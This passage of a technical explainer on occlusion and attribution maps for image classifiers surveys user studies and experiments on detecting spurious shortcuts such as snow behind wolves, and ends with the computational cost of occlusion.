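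van Busschbach counts the first and third as successes. The additional highlights also have plausible causes in the training photographs. All the wolves were brown, and most had some part of the body where the leg is. In some of the wolf pictures the snow surrounded the animal, which could explain the white area at the upper left. If so, the explanations revealed accidental patterns that van Busschbach hadn't planned, which is closer to how people would want to use LIME in practice than finding the snow was.

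The second explanation was blank because greying out superpixels never changed the label, which implies that van Busschbach fitted LIME to labels rather than probabilities. The probability of "wolf" would almost certainly have changed a little as different superpixels turned grey, and fitting LIME to it would have given them nonzero weights.

The classifier is a logistic regression on raw pixels. Its logit is a weighted sum of pixel values, so one can calculate exactly how much greying out each superpixel changes it. The thesis doesn't compare these changes with LIME's weights, so the main evidence that the explanations are right is that they highlight the snow, as van Busschbach expected.

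## Whether the maps help people notice a shortcut

A correct map helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. The 27-student test left it mostly unclear whether they do, and it used LIME rather than a sliding square. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger experiment in which some people saw occlusion maps. The researchers deliberately biased their own husky-versus-wolf classifier towards the background, then asked people to predict its answers instead of asking whether they trusted it.

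### Predicting the classifier's answers

Someone who has worked out a classifier's rule should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph. In each of the experiment's three rounds, participants studied five photographs, each with the classifier's answer and, in most groups, a map. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs without maps. They could look back at the study photographs while predicting, so the test didn't depend on memory.

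Colin and colleagues left the maps out of the test because a map can reveal the classifier's answer. If a method stamped a "W" on every picture the classifier called a wolf, people could predict the classifier's answers perfectly without learning anything about how it works.

The score for a method compares people who studied with its maps to people who studied the same photographs without any:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

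Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for a new photograph $x$, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ photographs with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied them without maps. A method's overall utility is the average of this ratio over the three rounds. For occlusion the ratios were 1.27, 1.14 and 1.24, so its overall utility is 1.22.

The formula doesn't use the true label, so a person who correctly predicts that the classifier will call a husky a wolf gets credit. Colin and colleagues chose photographs so that half of the classifier's answers were wrong, to stop people from scoring well by just naming the animal. Someone who named every animal correctly would score 50%.

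The study had 1,150 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. After checks on whether participants had understood the instructions and were paying attention, 723 remained in the analysis, across three scenarios. The husky scenario had 242 people, each in one of eight groups. Six groups saw maps from different attribution methods, one saw no maps, and one saw control maps.

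Colin and colleagues made the control maps without using the classifier. These maps marked whatever stands out to the eye in a photograph. The researchers included them because any colourful map might make people look harder at the photographs. If that were the only benefit, the control maps would help as much as the real ones.

### Results for huskies and wolves

Five of the six methods use gradients. One maps the plain gradient, and another multiplies it by the input. Integrated gradients adds up gradients on the way from an all-zero image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of it. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map. The sixth method is occlusion. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly:

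| Maps during study | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Control | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| Gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
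| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Three methods did significantly better than no maps: Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034). Since the control maps didn't help, extra attention to the photographs can't explain the gain from occlusion.

Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. With 30 people per group, the gap between 62.9% and 61.4% is three answers out of 210, and in their second scenario the control group did slightly better than the group without maps.

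Occlusion maps helped some people notice the shortcut, but far from everyone. If everyone who worked out the rule got all seven answers right in the third round, and everyone else did as well as the people without maps, then the rise from 62.9% to 78.1% means the maps revealed the rule to about four in ten of the people who would otherwise have missed it. Nearly everyone in the 27-student test mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but those students had some training, and mentioning snow is easier than using it to predict seven answers.

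The occlusion maps were crude. The square was a tenth as wide as the image and moved by its own width, so each map came from 100 tiles that didn't overlap. Colin and colleagues filled each tile with zeros and recorded the logit. Each tile hid only 1% of the picture, so if any small patch of snow had been enough for "wolf", the maps would not have shown it. People learned from the maps, which suggests this wasn't usually the case. The researchers tried only one set of settings, so others might have worked better or worse.

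The classifier also differed slightly from the original. Colin and colleagues say they used the same model as Ribeiro and colleagues, an Inception network, but the original was a separate classifier that took its inputs from an Inception network.

### Leaves and foxes

The second scenario used a classifier that looked at leaves to tell two plant families apart. Colin and colleagues picked families with similar leaf shapes, so that people would have to notice something subtler, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. Occlusion had a utility of 1.10, which wasn't significantly better than showing no maps. The plain gradient, which had tied for last among the real methods on huskies, tied for first here with 1.13 (p = 0.004).

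They suggest that this depends on the size of the cue. A background is large, so a coarse map from occlusion or Grad-CAM marks it clearly, while a gradient map breaks it into scattered dots. Leaf veins are fine, and an occluding square a tenth as wide as the picture is too large to isolate them.

Utility scores from different scenarios aren't directly comparable. People without maps already predicted about 75% of the leaf classifier's answers, so perfect prediction would have given a utility of only about 1.3. In the husky scenario, the maximum was about 1.6.

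In the third scenario, no method helped. The classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with no planted shortcut. People had to predict whether it would label an image "kit fox" or "red fox", two species it often confused. In the third round, people without maps got 58.8% right and people who had studied occlusion maps got 55.1%. Occlusion's utility was 0.92 and Grad-CAM's was 0.90, but the differences between the groups weren't significant, so these results aren't evidence that the maps did harm.

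### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Colin and colleagues' explanation is that an attribution map shows where in the picture the evidence the classifier uses is, but not what that evidence is. If a map marks a fox's ears, the reader still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their pointed shape, their breadth or the colour of their fur. Occlusion maps always have this limit because the square hides the ears' shape, colour and texture together, so the score would be the same whichever one the classifier depended on.

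People can notice the snow shortcut because the maps mark the background. If a classifier is telling two fox species apart, the maps may mark the same body parts in both, and people have to work out for themselves what it is using in those parts.

To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked as most important and measured how similar the patches from the two classes looked, using a measure that approximates human judgement. For occlusion, the similarity was 0.28 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 for leaves and 0.41 for foxes. They suggest that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, however accurate the maps are.

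One of their results doesn't fit a simple similarity threshold. The patches that integrated gradients marked on the leaves had a similarity of 0.411, at least as high as for any method on the foxes, yet those maps helped people significantly (p = 0.03). Three scenarios are also too few to separate the effect of similarity from that of everything else that differed between them.

Another plausible reason for the failure on foxes is that the fox classifier's mistakes had many different causes, too many for people to learn from 15 photographs. The husky classifier had a simple rule because Colin and colleagues had planted one. If so, people could have understood every fox map they saw and still failed to predict the classifier's next answer.

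They also checked whether the maps failed on foxes because the maps were less accurate or too complicated to read. The methods' deletion scores didn't explain the failure, and some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to people in the other two scenarios. A good deletion score is therefore a poor reason to expect that a map will help anyone. Complexity, measured roughly by how well each map compressed as a JPEG file, didn't explain the failure either, although simpler maps were more useful for huskies.

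### Cats, horses and animals made of blocks

Other studies with comparison groups also found little or no benefit, though they didn't test occlusion. Alqaraawi and colleagues used only layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that works backwards through the network. They had tried LIME in pilot studies, but most people preferred maps that traced the outlines of objects.

In one study, 64 participants had to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures, after looking at 12 similar examples per picture. The half who saw maps of the examples got 60.7% right, against 55.1% for the other half (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one picture out of 14.

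People mostly failed to predict the network's mistakes. Across all the groups, their predictions were right for 79.4% of the pictures in which the network correctly found the animal, but for only 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They predicted that the network would be correct 67.3% of the time, but it was correct for 42.9% of the pictures. Someone who assumes that a classifier is right won't look for the cases that would expose a shortcut.

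The maps did change what people paid attention to. Of the features that people in the map groups thought the network used, 83.9% were things a map can mark on or near the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% in the other groups. People without maps mentioned background and colour more often. The network may have relied on legs and ears, in which case the maps directed people to the right features. But Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps might lead people to neglect properties of the whole image, such as contrast or lighting, because no group of pixels stands for them. They add that a map can't mark something that isn't there, so the maps were nearly empty when the network missed an animal.

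Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) studied cues that lie in the same place in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. The animals' colour and the shape of their blocks were also made partly predictive of the species, and the researchers confirmed that their classifier used both. They chose these two cues partly because colour and block shape occupy the same pixels, which makes them difficult for attribution maps.

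The researchers compared two kinds of explanation, neither of them an occlusion map or any other attribution map, with a simple grid of 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. The two kinds were counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture that a network has altered to change the classifier's answer, and concepts, which are groups of pictures with highlighted regions that activate the classifier in a similar way. Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Of the 240 participants, 192 passed the checks.

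People with the sorted grid got 80.8% right and people with counterfactuals got 84.5%, which wasn't a significant difference. People with concepts got only 32.2% right. Sixt and colleagues had expected concepts to do badly because highlighting a region doesn't separate the attributes in it. One participant noticed that the animal was highlighted and the background wasn't, and wrote that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". An occlusion map of the same animal wouldn't show which of these mattered either.

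With the counterfactuals, 82.3% of people correctly called colour relevant, against 59.2% with the grid. A counterfactual can show what changed as well as where, such as an animal turning from blue to red while its outline stays the same. But slight changes in the background misled some people into thinking that the background mattered, and accuracy on that question fell from 95.8% to 79.0%.

The grid's success shows the risk of making comparisons without a baseline. A grid needs only the classifier's outputs, so a tester can make one before computing any maps.

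### Explanations that try to show what

In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), one of Colin's co-authors, concludes that attribution maps are good enough to find biases in simple settings but not to understand a classifier in complex ones. He proposes using concept explanations to show what the network detects, and presents CRAFT, a method for producing them.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a version of Colin's experiment to test their own method, also called VisionLogic, alongside CRAFT and an older concept method called ACE. After screening, 465 participants remained, 161 of them in the husky scenario. None of them saw occlusion maps, but VisionLogic uses a similar test. It blurs boxes in the picture and recomputes one of the network's internal features, starting with a small area and usually enlarging it until the feature falls below a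 threshold. Participants saw the boxes that passed this test.

| Maps during study, husky scenario | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 68.6% | 70.3% | 1 |
| CRAFT | 55.5% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 0.89 |
| ACE | 60.4% | 71.1% | 74.6% | 1.01 |
| VisionLogic | 74.8% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 1.25 |

VisionLogic helped significantly (p = 0.03 against no explanations), but neither CRAFT nor ACE did. VisionLogic's 1.25 isn't directly comparable with occlusion's 1.22, because people in this experiment studied 5, 10 and 15 photographs in the three rounds instead of 5 each time. Those without explanations also did better than the same group in Colin's experiment, which leaves less room for improvement.

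The result for CRAFT doesn't settle whether concepts are better than maps either. Geng and colleagues were testing their own method against its rivals, and they showed all three methods' results as boxes to keep the display the same. That may have hidden some of what CRAFT normally shows.

On kit foxes and red foxes, VisionLogic's utility was 0.98, and again none of the explanations helped. But people without explanations already predicted 84% to 89% of the answers in this test, compared with 59% to 62% in Colin's version, so it had much less room to show a benefit. No study has yet shown that a concept explanation helps people on a task where occlusion maps did not.

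### Shortcuts nobody suspects

Colin's participants weren't told about the snow, but they knew that the classifier made mistakes and that their job was to find its rule. A person checking a classifier before a hospital uses it may have no particular reason to suspect a shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted three shortcuts in separate classifiers: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check that a classifier had learned its shortcut, they added the cue to images without it and counted how often the classifier switched to the class associated with that cue.

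Adebayo and colleagues ran a user study in which 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use. They warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The study tested three kinds of explanation, none of them occlusion: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the tester has already chosen.

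In the group that got no warning, the median rating for classifiers with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the three kinds led people to reject the bad classifiers. Even in the group that got a warning, only TCAV brought the median down to 2.

"Ineffective" is slightly harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps gave sound classifiers a median rating of 4 and bad ones a 3, while people without explanations gave both a 4. So the maps may have made people a little more cautious about the bad classifiers. Ratings also depend on people's standards, not just their understanding. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, people called a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

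An attribution map, including one made by occlusion, can't mark the tag in an image that doesn't contain it, so a tester who happens to look only at such images won't learn about the tag from the maps. A tester who already suspects the tag can choose images that contain it, which is why Adebayo and colleagues recommend attribution maps only for confirming a suspicion about a visible cue.

They also computed maps with four gradient methods, and the maps often marked the tag even for classifiers that didn't rely on it. Occlusion should be less prone to this error, because covering a tag that a classifier ignores shouldn't change the output much, unless the fill itself affects the output. The blurred background was hard to detect with the gradient methods even when the testers knew about it. It would probably be hard to detect with a sliding square too, since covering one part of the background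 leaves the rest of the blur in view.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, another paper from 2022, is more hopeful. Its full title says that some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a way to score any type of explanation on that task. A high score would mean that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but a user study would still be needed to find out whether people notice it.

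### Why snow is an easy case

Snow is unusually easy to identify on an occlusion map. It covers a large area, so a coarse occluding square can detect it, and it lies beside the animal, so viewers can tell which of the two the map is marking. Snow is also familiar, whereas a chest drain is much smaller and someone without medical training might not recognize it when it's highlighted.

The choice of photographs made the shortcut even easier to notice. Half of the classifier's answers in Colin's experiment were wrong, so people could not predict its answer from the animal but could often predict it from the background. An ordinary collection would contain far fewer photographs that the classifier got wrong.

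Even here, the map doesn't fully identify the cue. A light background was enough for the classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues built to answer "wolf", so a person who had learned "snow means wolf" from the maps would predict its answers well on most photographs but would wrongly expect it to answer "husky" for a husky on pale sand.

The shortcut would be much harder to notice in the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons, which classified images by the object's position. Covering the star would remove the only object in that position, so the score for "star" would probably fall and the map would mark the star. A network that actually recognized stars would produce the same map, so the map would give no reason to suspect a shortcut.

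## From one map to a claim about the model

Moving the star to another corner would distinguish the two networks, because only the one that relies on position would change its answer. A map shows only which parts of one picture affected one classifier's output, and several rules usually fit that result. The tester can use the map to form a hypothesis, such as "this classifier answers 'wolf' when there is snow". To test it, they need other pictures, chosen or altered so that the competing rules predict different answers.

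Ribeiro and colleagues similarly say of LIME that a feature that matters near one image may not matter to the model overall, and vice versa. They propose showing people a small set of explanations that together cover the features that matter most often. This works for text, because a word such as "Posting" is the same feature in every document. But superpixel 12 may be snow in one photograph and an ear in the next, so a tester can't simply average its scores across photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest matching superpixels by a property such as colour, but leave that to future work.

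A tester can get around the problem by naming the cue. If the cue is snow, they can look for it in every photograph, wherever it appears, and run the same test on all of them.

### A table of animals and backgrounds

The tester needs four kinds of photograph: wolves and huskies, each with and without snow. For each kind, the tester records how often the classifier answers "wolf". A classifier that follows a pure snow rule gives this result:

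| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 100% | 0% |
| Husky | 100% | 0% |

The background effect $B$ is the average change from adding snow while keeping the animal the same. The animal effect $A$ is the average change from replacing a husky with a wolf while keeping the background the same:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_{WS} - w_{WN}) + (w_{HS} - w_{HN})\big]$$

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w_{WS} - w_{HS}) + (w_{WN} - w_{HN})\big]$$

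Here $w_{WS}$ is the percentage of "wolf" answers for wolves on snow, $w_{HN}$ is the percentage for huskies without snow, and so on. The pure snow rule has a background effect of 100 points and an animal effect of 0. A classifier that recognized the animals perfectly would have the reverse. Both would classify all of Ribeiro and colleagues' training photographs correctly, because those fill only the top left and bottom right cells. The other two cells, wolves without snow and huskies on snow, distinguish the two classifiers.

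Most real classifiers would fall in between. Suppose one answers "wolf" for 95% of wolves on snow, 60% of wolves without snow, 40% of huskies on snow and 5% of huskies without snow. Its background effect is 35 points and its animal effect is 55. If 95% of the wolf photographs have snow and 95% of the husky photographs don't, the classifier is right 93% of the time, which looks fine. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, it is right 77.5% of the time.

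If the two animals count equally, the background effect can also be calculated from accuracy alone, as the accuracy on photographs with the usual background minus the accuracy on those with the unusual one. In the example, that is 95% minus 60%.

The tester can fill the unusual cells in three ways. Real photographs of wolves without snow contain no editing marks but may differ in other ways, such as the season or the presence of a zoo fence. Hiding the snow in an existing photograph keeps the wolf the same, but the fill may distort the output. Pasting a husky onto snow puts the cue behind the other class but may leave a visible seam. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a background effect that appears with all three is much more convincing than one that appears with only one.

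### Necessary or sufficient

Two classifiers can have the same background and animal effects but follow different rules:

| Rule for answering "wolf" | Wolf, snow | Wolf, no snow | Husky, snow | Husky, no snow | Background effect | Animal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| A wolf | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| A wolf and snow | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 | 50 |
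| A wolf or snow | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50 | 50 |

If the classifier answers "wolf" only when a picture contains both a wolf and snow, snow is necessary but not sufficient, because removing the snow changes the answer and snow without a wolf doesn't produce it. If either one is enough, snow is sufficient but not necessary when the picture contains a wolf.

An occlusion test checks whether a feature is necessary for the label. In a photo of a wolf on snow, hiding all the snow would change the label under the "wolf and snow" rule, but not under the "wolf or snow" rule. The tester has to hide the wolf and keep the snow to find out whether snow is sufficient. Putting a husky on the snow is a stricter test, because the husky may count as evidence against "wolf", so a classifier that labels an empty snowfield "wolf" may still label the scene "husky" when there is a husky in it.

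Neither kind of evidence implies the other, and both can vary between photographs. A claim about the model should therefore give a rate, such as the percentage of wolf photographs in which hiding the snow changes the model's answer.

### People and tennis rackets

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) measured such rates for a ResNet-18 that listed the objects in photographs. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined the objects, so they could cover one kind of object with grey boxes in many photographs. When they covered the people in photographs that contained both a person and a tennis racket, the network's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time.

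Grey boxes can themselves change a network's answer, so Plumb and colleagues also tested unaltered photographs. The network detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people but only 41.2% in photographs without them. Grey boxes can't explain that gap, although rackets photographed without people may be harder to recognize for other reasons.

In photographs without rackets, the presence of people made false detections only 0.5 percentage points more common. So a person was often necessary for detecting a racket but rarely sufficient. In one of the exceptions, the network still reported a racket after the researchers had removed it. A gradient map of that photograph could have misled a tester, because it seemed to show that the network wasn't relying on the person. But when the researchers removed the person and left the racket, the network missed the racket.

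Plumb and colleagues then ran the test on about 2,700 pairs of objects. In 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some effects were negative, such as a cat counting as evidence against a tie. Not all 29 pairs are shortcuts, since forks, for example, do belong on dining tables.

Studying the training images wouldn't have revealed every pair on the list. People appeared in 54% of photographs with a toothbrush and 54% of all photographs, so a person's presence didn't help predict a toothbrush, but the network still used people as a cue for toothbrushes. In another experiment, Plumb and colleagues built training sets in which one object predicted another more and more reliably. For 5 of the 13 pairs, the resulting networks showed little or no sign of using the cue, even when it was almost perfectly predictive.

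### Repairing the shortcut

The second half of the SPIRE method retrains the network on added pictures of the rare combinations of objects. In one example, a training set of 200 photographs has 90 with both objects, 90 with neither, and 10 with each object alone. SPIRE adds altered copies until there are 90 of each of the four kinds, so one object no longer predicts the other.

Covering only people who were next to rackets could have trained the network to associate grey boxes with rackets. In this example, SPIRE therefore also covers rackets and pastes in both people and rackets, so that the editing marks are equally common in images with and without a racket.

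They graded the repair by average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a model ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. They calculated it on the original mix of photographs and again after reweighting them so that the cue didn't help. On all of COCO, the repair raised the reweighted score only from 46.2 to 47.3, and the original score fell from 64.1 to 63.7. The repair helped much more with a network that distinguished runways from streets, which had changed half of its answers about runways when the aeroplanes were hidden. Its reweighted score rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while its original score fell from 95.0 to 92.8.

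Plumb and colleagues also tested a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign and had learned to use a brightly coloured sticker next to some of them. Repair raised the reweighted score from 71.0 to 76.4. But the collection had too few malignant lesions with stickers to measure accuracy on them, so they had to use altered images for that group. Medical collections may often have this problem, because the group that would reveal the shortcut is the one with the fewest patients.

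### Replacing the background

Hiding one kind of object tests only one suspected cue. Researchers can test all the surroundings together by replacing the whole background, although this doesn't show which part of it mattered. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs.

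Their most useful comparison was between two sets of images in which objects had been pasted onto new backgrounds. In one set, the background came from a photograph of the same class, so a bird went onto another bird's background. In the other, it came from a random class. Both sets have rough edges and traces of the old background, so a difference in accuracy should come mainly from the new background. With random backgrounds, accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

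The control matters because pasting alone lowered accuracy by between 6 and 21 points compared with the original photographs, even when the background came from the same class. Someone who compared random backgrounds only with the originals would have attributed the whole drop to the change of background.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the background alone was sufficient by covering the object with a tiled strip of its own background. With no object in the picture, the networks trained on the nine classes got 42% to 46% right and those trained on ImageNet got 12% to 21%, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this may come from the outline of the covered area, which differs between an insect and a bus, for example. A network trained only on objects against black still got about 23% right on pictures with the object covered.

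Xiao and colleagues also measured how often the background was necessary for a correct answer. They report that for 35% of the test images, the network they trained on the original photographs was right on the whole picture but wrong when the object was on a random background. They did not correct this figure for the effect of pasting, so the true share is probably lower.

They also searched for the worst possible background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found one that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary background would fool the network.

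Training on random backgrounds nearly eliminated the difference between the two pasted sets, but the model lost some accuracy on the original photographs. SPIRE had the same trade-off on runways. When a cue is useful in the test collection, a model that stops using it will usually lose some accuracy there.

### More recent measurements

These experiments used networks that are now old. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. They measured how far each background was from the object, rather than classing it as matching or not. To do this, they ranked ImageNet's classes by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent them. For a bird, a background from a photograph of another bird is close, and one from a photograph of a television is far.

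Accuracy declined with distance in all 35 models, falling by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the farthest. With the object removed and the gap inpainted, six representative models still picked the right class out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the pictures on average. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it rose on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with signs of people. The shape of the curve also depends on how distance is defined, and it changed when Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by WordNet, a database of word meanings. So the result supports a general claim that these models use backgrounds, but not a prediction for a particular object and background.

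A model that gives a wrong answer on a new background may still have recognized the object. Bersch and colleagues found errors in one vision transformer where many individual patches still pointed to the right class, but the final output didn't. The background can apparently outweigh the evidence for the right class.

The same table works for newer models that answer questions about a picture in words. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked such models whether a certain object was in a photograph. They had GPT-4 suggest cues that often accompany the object, then used an object detector to find photographs in which each cue was clearly present or absent. Llama 3.2 recognized a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. When there was no hydrant, it wrongly reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes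 as in random pictures.

For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, accuracy averaged 88.0% with the cue and 67.6% without it. These averages use the cue with the largest gap for each object, chosen from up to 32 suggestions, so they probably overstate the gap for a typical cue. Picking the largest of many gaps can also produce a large one by chance, but Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and report that chance doesn't explain them. They warn against using the gaps to rank models.

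They also tried hiding the object by dropping the tokens that represented it, but the models still often reported that it was there. Describing the misleading cues in the question didn't help much either. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, so the size of these effects may differ in the strongest current models.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a benchmark for models of this kind that tests each suspected shortcut on many pictures instead of one. Each of the 124 suspected shortcuts comes from a question about a real photograph. The benchmark adds ten questions about synthetic pictures with the same cue, for a total of 1,364 questions. If a model gets only the original question wrong, the error may have been peculiar to that photograph.

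### Showing the classifier only part of the image

Sufficiency can also be part of a classifier's design. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) trained a classifier together with a second network that selects which parts of each picture to keep. Noise with the same average brightness and contrast as the picture replaces the rest. The classifier then labels the picture from the parts that remain, so those parts must have been enough for that label.

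The classifier was right for 68.0% of masked ImageNet pictures and 69.8% of complete ones, although the masks removed about half of the image information. On lung CT scans, its accuracy was 71.2% with or without the masks. The masked scans left out some areas that occlusion and gradient maps marked as important. These results don't necessarily conflict, because hiding an area can lower the score for the right answer even if the classifier can reach that answer without it.

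Formby and colleagues say that their masks shouldn't be taken as a full account of the classifier's decision, because they aren't meant to recover everything that contributed to it. A mask's shape could also carry information about the area it hides, because the network that makes the masks receives the whole image and is trained alongside the classifier. The method can't audit an existing classifier, since it requires training a new one.

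A sufficient region isn't necessarily legitimate evidence for the class, either. For a classifier that follows the pure snow rule, a mask that keeps only the snow would be sufficient in every photograph of a wolf on snow.

### Cues with no location

All of these tests assume that the cue occupies some part of the picture. The sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' "retro" example covers all of it. An invented classifier shows what an occlusion map would look like in that case. Let $t$ be the fraction of the picture that is sepia, and let the logit for "retro" be

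$$z = -5 + 10t$$

For an entirely sepia photograph, $t$ is 1, the logit is 5 and the probability of "retro" is 0.993. If the tester divides the picture into 100 tiles and hides one with neutral grey, $t$ falls to 0.99 and the logit falls to 4.9. Every tile scores 0.1, whether it shows a face, a car or the sky. The map is flat, and software that rescales it to fill the full colour range would display either a blank picture or rounding errors.

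The flat map is correct, but it doesn't show which cue the classifier uses. A classifier that used brightness or the grain of old film could produce the same map. To identify the cue, the tester has to guess the property and change it across the whole image. Removing only the tint lowers the logit from 5 to −5 and the probability to 0.007.

A two-by-two table works here too, with old and modern scenes in the rows and sepia and ordinary colour in the columns. Tinting a photograph of a new car sepia pairs the cue with the other class, just as pasting a husky onto snow does. Tinting is easier in that it doesn't require cutting anything out.

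Automated searches tend to miss these cues. Hosseini and colleagues' filter removed suggestions such as "sunlight" because their object detector couldn't find them reliably. Plumb and colleagues' search covers only objects that someone has outlined. Even if neither search finds anything, the model may still depend on lighting, blur or the type of camera.

### Similar predictions, different maps

Even a correct map of one model may be a poor guide to another that performs equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, studied models that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They took six pretrained networks, left them unchanged, and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. The predictions of the two best, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated about equally well with people's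 ratings (0.62 and 0.63).

They then compared maps of the same images. One method was a version of the sliding-square test that hid squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide around every pixel and averaged the drops in the predicted rating. The correlation of these maps between different networks was close to zero on average. The main exception was VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks, at 0.35.

Some of the disagreement could be noise, since a square 3 pixels wide may have very little effect on the prediction. Re Depaolini and Hasson didn't measure this noise because retraining each model and comparing its new sliding-square maps with the old ones would have taken too much computation. They did make that comparison with LIME. Maps from retrained versions of the same model had average correlations of 0.76 to 0.88, while maps from different networks agreed much less. So noise probably isn't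 the whole explanation, although the retrained versions were more likely to agree because they shared the same unchanged network underneath.

Models with similar predictions can have different occlusion maps, because the maps are made from predictions on altered pictures, and models that agree on the originals may disagree on those. The pure snow rule and the perfect wolf detector agree on all the training photographs. But hiding the snow would affect only the snow rule, and hiding the wolf would affect only the wolf detector, so their maps would differ even though each set was right about its own classifier.

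A map is therefore evidence about the model that produced it. If a hospital replaces its classifier with a new one that is equally accurate, the old maps don't show what the new one depends on. A map also doesn't show what people use when they make the same judgement. Re Depaolini and Hasson investigated this question and concluded that maps from models that predict people's judgements well are only weak evidence about how people make them.

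Re Depaolini and Hasson drew one of their clearest findings about what the models used from correlations rather than a map. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were closely related (correlation 0.84), so a model could predict authenticity fairly well from quality alone. After they removed the part of each model's predictions that quality could explain, the remaining correlation with authenticity was 0.01 and 0.03 for the two VGG networks, which is indistinguishable from zero, and between 0.15 and 0.24 for the other four. Quality is largely a property of the whole image, so a map would have been a poor way to discover that the VGG networks relied on it.

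## Why the test needs so many forward passes, and how to reduce them

Checking a named cue, such as the snow behind a wolf, takes two forward passes per photograph. A tester with no particular cue in mind needs an occlusion map, which takes one forward pass for every position of the mask and can require tens of thousands of passes for one photograph.

### Counting the passes

Suppose the image is a square $L$ pixels wide, the mask is $k$ pixels wide and the stride is $s$. The mask starts flush with the left edge and has $L - k$ pixels of room to move, so it fits in $\lfloor (L-k)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions along each row. There are as many rows as positions in a row, and the original image needs a pass too:

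$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{L-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2 + 1$$

The table gives the number of forward passes for an image 224 pixels wide and a mask 32 pixels wide. The times assume 5 milliseconds per pass for illustration, but the real figure depends on the network and the computer.

| Stride | Mask positions | Time for one image | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | 0.25 seconds | 42 minutes |
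| 8 | 625 | 3.1 seconds | 8.7 hours |
| 2 | 9,409 | 47 seconds | 5.4 days |
| 1 | 37,249 | 3.1 minutes | 22 days |

By comparison, hiding one named cue in 10,000 photographs takes 20,000 passes, or 100 seconds.

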